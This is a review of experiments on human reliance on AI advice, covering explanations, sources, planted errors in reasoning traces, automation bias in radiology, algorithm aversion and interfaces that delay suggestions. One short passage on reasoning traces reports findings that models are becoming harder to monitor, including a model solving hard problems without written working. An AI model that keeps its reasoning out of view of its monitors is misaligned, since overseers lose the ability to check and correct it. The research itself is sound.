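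Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question (28% with an explanation and 71% without, when the answer was right). Sources had the effect designers want from an explanation, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Even those who clicked usually stayed with the wrong answer, although the sources were genuine and mostly accurate. Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

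Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. In the explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil, Theta gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and with only three of them, the difference may partly reflect the questions in which they occurred.

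The best format depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates in the table held for any AI, sources alone would give better results than an explanation alone when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, an explanation alone would give better results, because accepting right answers would matter more than rejecting wrong ones. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people who saw both would get 74% of answers right, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

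Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many of them thought its explanations described how it had arrived at its answers, although such explanations often do not. Three people who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea. Participants opened sources 64% of the time in this first study and 26% of the time in the experiment, perhaps because people check more when they know a researcher is watching.

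### Arguments for a wrong verdict

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) examined how far an AI's arguments for wrong answers can sway people. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw explanations written by GPT-3. The researchers call the wrong verdicts "deceptive", but GPT-3 had no plan to deceive anyone, because they had told it which verdict to defend.

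In the 2024 version of the paper, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, so the verdict alone accounted for more than two thirds of the total shift in both cases.

Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that this is because false claims are more novel or more emotional. A simpler reason may be that people start out mostly right, so their ratings can change more in the wrong direction than in the right one. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can go down by three after a misleading one.

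Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist answers that come to mind too quickly, made no significant difference to how much wrong verdicts misled people. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation. Nobody tested their actual knowledge, so they may have been overconfident.

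Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the misleading explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it could be true without making the verdict true. For example, GPT-3 defended a false headline about an organisation announcing an event with a provocative name by describing the organisation's plans for a bus tour. A reader doesn't need to know whether the tour or the event is real to notice that the tour doesn't establish the event. Newer models write much more coherently than GPT-3, so their misleading explanations will probably have this kind of noticeable flaw less often.

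### Finding the error in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace should make checking easier, since a reader can go through it one step at a time. Two teams have tested this by planting errors in traces and asking people to find them.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one reasoning trace each. In each trace, an AI used a picture and a short description of a social situation to judge whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some traces were sound. The researchers had altered the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

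| Trace | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 16% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Missing step | 39% |

Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, but a reader has to think of a missing step to notice its absence. In the trace for a pulmonary embolism, for example, every sentence could be correct even though the model might never have checked whether the dark area was in a vein. Some readers may also have noticed the gap and thought the step too obvious to mention.

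Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the traces the researchers profiled from six AI models, accounting for roughly 56% to 68% of them. The same models had the most trouble with missing steps when asked to find the planted errors. A prompt that specifically asked about missing steps raised the detection rate to 90% but also led to false alarms on half of the sound traces.

Readers also reported errors in more of the traces with cautious wording ("might", "perhaps") than of those with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"), 50% compared with 41%. Their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect.

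Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as those who read a trace without errors. Missing the error may not have caused the agreement, because people who already liked the verdict may have read less carefully. All participants were also asked directly about errors, which is a stronger prompt to look for them than most users get.

Readers did far better in Lim and colleagues' comparison of layouts, at least with plain step-by-step text. With that layout, they identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in only 8% of correct traces. With the most popular layout, which begins with a plan and was the favourite of 26% of participants, they identified the faulty step 57% of the time and reported errors in 19% of correct traces.

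The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results. Lim and colleagues used arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, with traces of about four steps. The planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, which readers could check against the problem. Readers couldn't check the moral situations this way, and they could accept the verdict without needing the reasoning. Neither study used the long traces that current models can produce.

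Some of a model's reasoning may not be written down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are getting harder to oversee, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in its tests GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

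### Why the results differ

The quality of the AI's output explains a good deal. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right suggestions by x percentage points and of wrong ones by y points. By the formula for joint accuracy with two possible answers, where a is the AI's own accuracy, the explanation helps when

a × x > (1 − a) × y

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, x was 11 and y was 4.6 for explanations without sources. With those values, explanations improve accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 30% of the time, even though they increase overreliance. As in the early classifier experiments, an explanation that only persuades people can appear to help if the AI is accurate enough. GPT-4 alone did better than the radiologists, so any format that led them to accept more of its correct answers could improve their accuracy.

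GPT-4 also improved the screening at MIT Solve, but the extra agreement from its rationales did not help. This may be because GPT-4 helped mainly on objective criteria, and its opinions on subjective ones were no better than the screeners' own. Since the rationales raised agreement only on subjective criteria, screeners would then have replaced one reasonable opinion with another. Lane and colleagues did not test this directly.

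The other recurring factor is how easily people can check a claim. The rationales at MIT Solve were most persuasive where no facts could settle the matter. Kim's participants relied less on wrong answers when they had sources or could see a contradiction, and readers found errors in arithmetic more easily than in moral arguments. This agrees with Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. The theory explains the radiologists' results less well, because they could compare every step with the image but repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who saw no steps.

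Expertise is a weaker explanation for these results than it first appears. The 72 experts at MIT Solve responded to rationales in the same way as the 156 community volunteers, which counts against the idea that radiologists can judge an argument about a scan while amateurs are swayed by good writing. But these experts were employees, sponsors or reviewers of the programme, and may have known no more than the volunteers about a particular health technology. No experiment here gave the same explanations to people with and without tested knowledge of the subject.

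Time pressure might also matter. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research which found that superficial features of an explanation had more influence on people who lacked time or knowledge. The radiologists had unlimited time, which is rare at the end of a night shift. But none of these experiments varied the time available, so they can't show whether it accounts for any of the differences.

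A more decisive experiment would give radiologists the same diagnoses with and without the written steps, let some work at their own pace while hurrying others, and include many more wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step group, so the evidence on how radiologists handle errors in this format comes from 23 people and those four cases.

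## Experiments on cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from the best use of the information a person has. To show such a bias, an experiment must establish what a rational person would have done with the same information. A radiologist who repeats an AI's wrong diagnosis may still have reasoned well, because following advice that is usually right will sometimes lead to mistakes.

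### When accepting a wrong suggestion is reasonable

Suppose a scan shows either a clot or no clot. The radiologist is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

P(AI is right, given that they disagree) = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p]

If the radiologist is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, they disagree on 34 scans in 100. The AI is right on 27 of these and the radiologist on 7. A radiologist who knows these rates, but can't tell the 27 from the 7, should switch to the AI's answer every time. The radiologist would then get 90 scans right instead of 70 but would also accept all ten of the AI's errors, so an observer who looked only at those ten scans would see complete overreliance.

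The probability is above one half whenever a is greater than p, so it is rational to follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than you are. Low accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong is therefore not enough to show a bias.

Doing worse with an AI is stronger evidence of bias when it happens on cases that people could have identified in advance. If radiologists do worse with the AI whenever it displays a probability near 50%, they would have done better to ignore those predictions, as an ideal decision-maker could have. Experimenters can also change something irrelevant to the right answer, such as the order of the evidence, and see whether decisions change. A third approach is to show people which of two forecasters is better and then let them bet on one.

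### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the system failed to flag. Both probably occur because people rely on the AI's output instead of completing their own search. They may stop looking once an alert gives them an answer, or assume there is nothing to find when no alert appears.

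In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

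| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions instead of readings with and without AI. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the right ones accounted for the rest of the gap between right and wrong suggestions.

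In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment also can't separate bias from justified deference. By a standard rule for estimating a rate from a few observations, someone who knows that an adviser has been right ten times out of ten should put the probability that it will be right the next time at 11/12, or about 92%. Radiologists who noticed the AI's perfect start therefore had good reason to defer to it, at least until its errors became apparent.

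Other experiments also measure how people perform without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% with the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' accuracy fell from 63% alone to 53% with AI on cases where the AI was inaccurate. These comparisons show that the AI's advice caused errors, but a person weighing the advice rationally could have made some of them too.

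For errors of omission, Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the British breast-screening service, who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median share they found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Looking less is sensible if an AI rarely misses a cancer, but the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the habit hurt the readers' performance much more than it would in a clinic.

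Some of this behaviour may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made people significantly less accurate whether it was labelled as human or AI.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

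### Giving the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) directly compared radiologists with a rational benchmark. The study recruited 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray either by itself or with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some judged the same patients with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

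The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain. The radiologists could see how certain the AI was, so an ideal decision-maker would have avoided this drop in accuracy.

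To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its output when the condition is present divided by the probability of that output when the condition is absent. A rational person who correctly judges this strength has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues define "automation bias" as b greater than d and "automation neglect" as b less than d. Their best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so on average the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight.

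Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI provides independent evidence with a strength of 8. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would report only about 34%.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't explain why the AI made some judgements worse, because someone who makes only this mistake still improves their judgement, just by less than they could. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

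Where 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and estimate a 50% chance of disease, while the AI, working from the same shadow, gives 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence will raise the estimate, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But since both figures come from the same shadow, the AI's lower one may be a reason to reduce the estimate. In the data, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, whereas the rational benchmark lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory, showing that extra information can hurt a decision-maker who treats overlapping evidence as independent, although it can't hurt a rational one.

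The benchmark assumes correct beliefs about the AI, and Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. The radiologists could learn about the AI from its performance figures, 50 example cases and a note that it used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, but the results held under several other definitions. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and radiologists might give a current one more weight.

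These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because people can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow many of its mistakes. In the mammography experiment, ratings were wrong more often when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but without unaided readings we can't tell whether b was above or below d.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one sees or gives. People may start from that answer and stop adjusting too soon, or the answer may bring to mind evidence that supports it. The anchor can be the AI's suggestion or the person's own first answer, and in the second case anchoring leads to underreliance on the AI. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion therefore replaces one possible anchor with another.

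Researchers can test for anchoring by randomly assigning people to see the AI's suggestion before or after they form their own view. The order of the evidence should not change a rational person's conclusion, so a difference between the groups' final answers would suggest anchoring, even if the researchers do not know how reliable the AI is.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers weaker evidence. Ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then again with AI, for a total of 2,230 readings. They changed their rating in only 9.7% of these. Their confidence changed in 19.2%, and it rose more often than it fell. Anchoring on their own first answers would produce this pattern, but so would an AI that usually agreed with them. None of the residents saw the AI first, so the study can't separate these two explanations.

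Agarwal and colleagues varied the order and found no evidence that it affected the quality of diagnoses. Radiologists' estimates also did not move towards an AI prediction they had seen in a session at least two weeks earlier, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a suggestion seen a few seconds ago.

Anchoring may also help explain a result from a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked on written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have stuck to their first diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They did not test this, and poor prompts could also explain the result.

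### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing view and to give it more weight than evidence against it. People with this bias would readily accept AI suggestions that match their view and find reasons to dismiss those that don't.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found something closer to the reverse. They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For every face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. Participants had a financial incentive to report their true beliefs.

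People moved further towards the AI's verdict when it contradicted a firm view than when they had been unsure, but hardly moved when it agreed with a firm view. After an "over 21" verdict, the average adjustment disappeared once someone's own estimate was above about 62%.

A standard rational calculation gives a different pattern. Suppose the AI's "over 21" verdict is four times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under. Then a participant who initially put the probability of "over 21" at 5% should move to 17%, one at 50% to 80%, and one at 70% to 90%. The participant at 50% should change most, but the one at 70%, who already agreed with the AI, should still become more confident. Participants instead seem to have treated agreement as uninformative.

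Kovach and colleagues hesitate to call this an error, because there is no single rational answer when people don't know how reliable the AI is. But about half the participants received the AI's accuracy figures, and they showed the same three patterns. People also have no stake in a stranger's age, whereas a doctor who has already told a patient the diagnosis may find it harder to accept a contradiction.

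### How explanations can feed a bias

People can read an AI's explanation selectively, but a verdict alone leaves little room for that. Suppose a radiologist suspects a clot and the AI's explanation mentions a filling defect in the right lower lobe. The radiologist looks there, sees a dark patch, and stops before considering that it might be a vein. Highlighted praise could have the same effect in the beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues.

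An explanation can also make someone count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of a clot, and an alert is four times as likely when there is a clot as when there isn't. The alert should raise the estimate to 80%. If the radiologist treats the accompanying heat map as separate evidence of the same strength, although it adds no information beyond the scan and the alert, the estimate will rise to 94%. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of double counting with AI predictions, but they did not test explanations, so the idea that heat maps make it worse is still a hypothesis.

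*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on a series of experiments, describes how explanations may give people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than they do. These explanations include analogies and conversations with a chatbot. The illusion can lead people to accept wrong suggestions because they believe they have checked the reasoning.

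*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that suggested a diagnosis and underlined the sentences in a child's records that it classified as signs of autism. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training got 0% of diagnoses right and those who had finished training got 67%, though the reported percentages imply that these figures come from four and six decisions respectively. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong. The underlining may have steered trainees towards evidence that fitted the suggestion, but no group saw the suggestion without it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment has the same problem because its interface could display a heat map with each suggestion, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)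 shows.

### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) proposed that it arises because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who chooses a detour that adds 20 minutes will dismiss the mistake, but may stop using a navigation app that suggested the same detour.

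They tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business school students had done from their application data. Before the main task, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both, and some neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The model would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

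People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose the model. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no results. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. The pattern was similar in a task with a wider gap between human and model error, where people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model.

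Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. This is hard to explain as reasonable learning, although losing some confidence in a model is sensible if you expected it to be nearly perfect. In one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, however, the effect was not significant among people who had seen the model do better.

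However, participants had to use either the model's forecasts or their own for every student. Someone who wanted to overrule the model on only a few students might have kept their own forecasts for that reason. The experiments also used simple statistical models and took place before most people had used AI at work.

Distrust after errors can also be justified if the AI is often wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 radiographers and students heat maps and diagnoses from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants' trust in AI fell between the start and end of the study, although each judged only three examinations and nobody told them the right answers.

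### Being seen to follow the AI

People may also reject good advice because of how they would look if they accepted it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would score them, and these scores affected their chances of being rehired at double the pay.

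The HR specialist saw only the final accuracy of some workers, but also saw how often the others had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the other group, and were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also did not become better at choosing when to switch. Either group would have done better by always taking the AI's answer.

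Almog describes a confidence threshold below which a worker should switch to the AI's answer. For a worker who cares only about accuracy, the threshold equals the AI's accuracy, here 85%. It falls if the worker expects a penalty for switching. At a threshold of 80%, a worker who is 82% sure would keep their own answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

The experiment randomised only what the evaluator could see, so it separates this cause of underreliance from a mistaken belief about the AI. The workers' caution may even have been sensible. Almog told them that the specialist was instructed to consider only expected accuracy, but returning workers who took on the evaluator's role penalised three switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good track records did not help. When asked which quality their public feedback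 should emphasise, workers whose use of AI might be disclosed were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

### Misjudging one's own skill

To follow an AI only when it is more likely than you to be right, you need to know how often you are right. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes it is 90% will override an 80% accurate AI whenever they disagree, and will stay at 60%. The Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability, could make this mistake most common among the people who would benefit most from help. He et al. found that misjudging one's own competence can cause underreliance, and that misjudging the AI's competence can cause overreliance.

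In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues changed people's confidence in their own forecasts without changing their skill. All 206 participants forecast students' success and saw the model's results, but some could earn a bonus by coming within 20 percentiles of the right answer, while the others faced stricter rules. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 out of 5, against 2.7) but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often, even though choosing it would have earned them more. Participants rated their confidence after making the choice, so some may have adjusted the rating to justify it.

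In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI, while neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. A hospital that gave AI only to its most senior radiologists, or only to its least accurate, might therefore miss many of those who would use it best.

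## Experiments on interfaces meant to prevent blind acceptance

If people overrely on an AI because they don't check its suggestions, designers can try to make them check. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt their own snap judgements, and cognitive forcing applies the same idea to AI suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, proposed it because they suspected that people act on a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely judge each explanation on its merits.

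### Three ways to delay a suggestion

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals and failed to recognise that ingredient in the rest. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

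In two of the designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs used cognitive forcing:

- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- **Answer first:** people gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

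The table shows how people did at finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. The benefit of forcing was smaller on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised fully correct answers on this task from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not significant.

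Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people did worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve meals. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%. If people gain 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lose 5 when it is right, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. These gains and losses would probably change with the AI's accuracy.

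People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among participants who scored high and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, though the second drop was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think and could widen the gap between the groups.

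The data don't clearly show that the two groups benefited differently. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the group that enjoyed thinking more and 17 points in the other group, and both gains were significant. The researchers analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in only one of them doesn't show that the groups differ. The people who enjoyed thinking more trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, while the other group rated both kinds of design about the same.

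### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, which is meant to stop them from anchoring on it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 study in which Green and Chen found that answering first improved people's decisions with an AI, but notes that the effect of the order is not entirely clear. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders and found no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance.

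The order didn't directly affect people's reported trust either, but it interacted with explanations and with how much people knew about the subject. Spillner and colleagues infer that an explanation's effect in one order may not carry over to the other. This matters for research as well as design, because many experimenters ask for a first answer just to measure how often people switch.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, give a reason to doubt that having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion does much to prevent blind acceptance. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes, and everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's answer. People were about as likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong (94 of 203 cases, 46%) as to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right (200 of 481 cases, 42%).

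In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of delay on a task like checking a passport. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real AI model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. None of the delays significantly changed overall accuracy compared with giving the same information immediately.

In one experiment, 80 people had to press a key to see the AI's verdict for half of the pairs. They did so 27% of the time. When they did, they were more likely to follow the verdict than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Having to ask made people less accurate when the AI was right and slightly, but not significantly, more accurate when it was wrong.

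In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict on each pair of faces, but for half of the pairs they saw its similarity score only if they asked. They asked for the score on 13% of these pairs and were then less likely to agree with the AI. They probably asked because they already doubted the verdict, and the score did little to reassure them.

The last experiment, with 86 people, included a design that displayed the AI's verdict only if it contradicted the person's first answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. For this design, that conclusion holds only for the pairs on which people saw a verdict, and these were the pairs on which they had already disagreed with the AI. Over all pairs, the figures point the other way:

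| | Verdict shown immediately | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Final answer differed from the AI when it was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |

The 38% has two parts. On about 26% of the AI's errors, people had already made the same mistake on their own, so no verdict appeared and they had no reason to reconsider. On another 12%, they switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. These percentages are imprecise because each person saw only three AI errors per design. Still, any interface that warns people only when they disagree with the AI gives no warning when both make the same mistake.

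The meal and face experiments may differ because people who looked again at a meal could see that the AI had missed the rice, while a second look at two similar faces gave them nothing new to check. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification, though nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

### Questions and confidence ratings

Other designs require more effort after the suggestion appears. In the diabetes experiment, participants saw the AI's answer first by itself and then with one of six aids (18 people per aid). The aids were a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request for the person's own confidence, questions from the AI to prompt reflection, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far.

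Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Asking people for their own confidence did not (p = 0.67), and neither did the reflective questions (p = 0.30), which Chen and colleagues suggest gave people too much to process. The chart's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.09). The paper is inconsistent about whether the written or the visual explanation also helped.

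With 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It also doesn't show that confidence scores work better than questions, because a significant result for one and not the other can arise by chance. Since each aid came after people had considered the question twice, some of the improvement may come from considering it a third time.

The kind of thinking an interface prompts may matter as well as the amount. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing designs on people checking an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. People missed the most errors with the "WhatIf" design and the fewest with "Assumptions", and these were the only two designs that differed significantly from each other.

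### Explaining why the AI disagrees with a likely answer

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's suggestion without addressing what the person was going to choose. A contrastive explanation compares the suggestion with that choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a retired woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The user reads that many people would recommend resistance training, and that the AI suggests pilates. The reason given is that resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

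The software predicted the likely answer with a statistical model of other people's choices. In the experiment, 628 people tried to choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional characters. People working alone were right about 30% of the time and the simulated AI about 71%. Participants judged 14 cases with help and then five without it. The last five tested what they had learned.

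| Explanation | Right with AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the suggestion only | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a likely answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had practised without AI got 32% right afterwards. Explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with a likely answer taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and the gain was larger for people who scored high on a test of open-mindedness. But none of the explanations reduced overreliance.

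One reason may be the design of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the "likely answer" in the comparison was even worse, so the explanation made the AI's suggestion look good and never mentioned the right answer. A fairer test would include cases where the AI is wrong and the likely answer is right.

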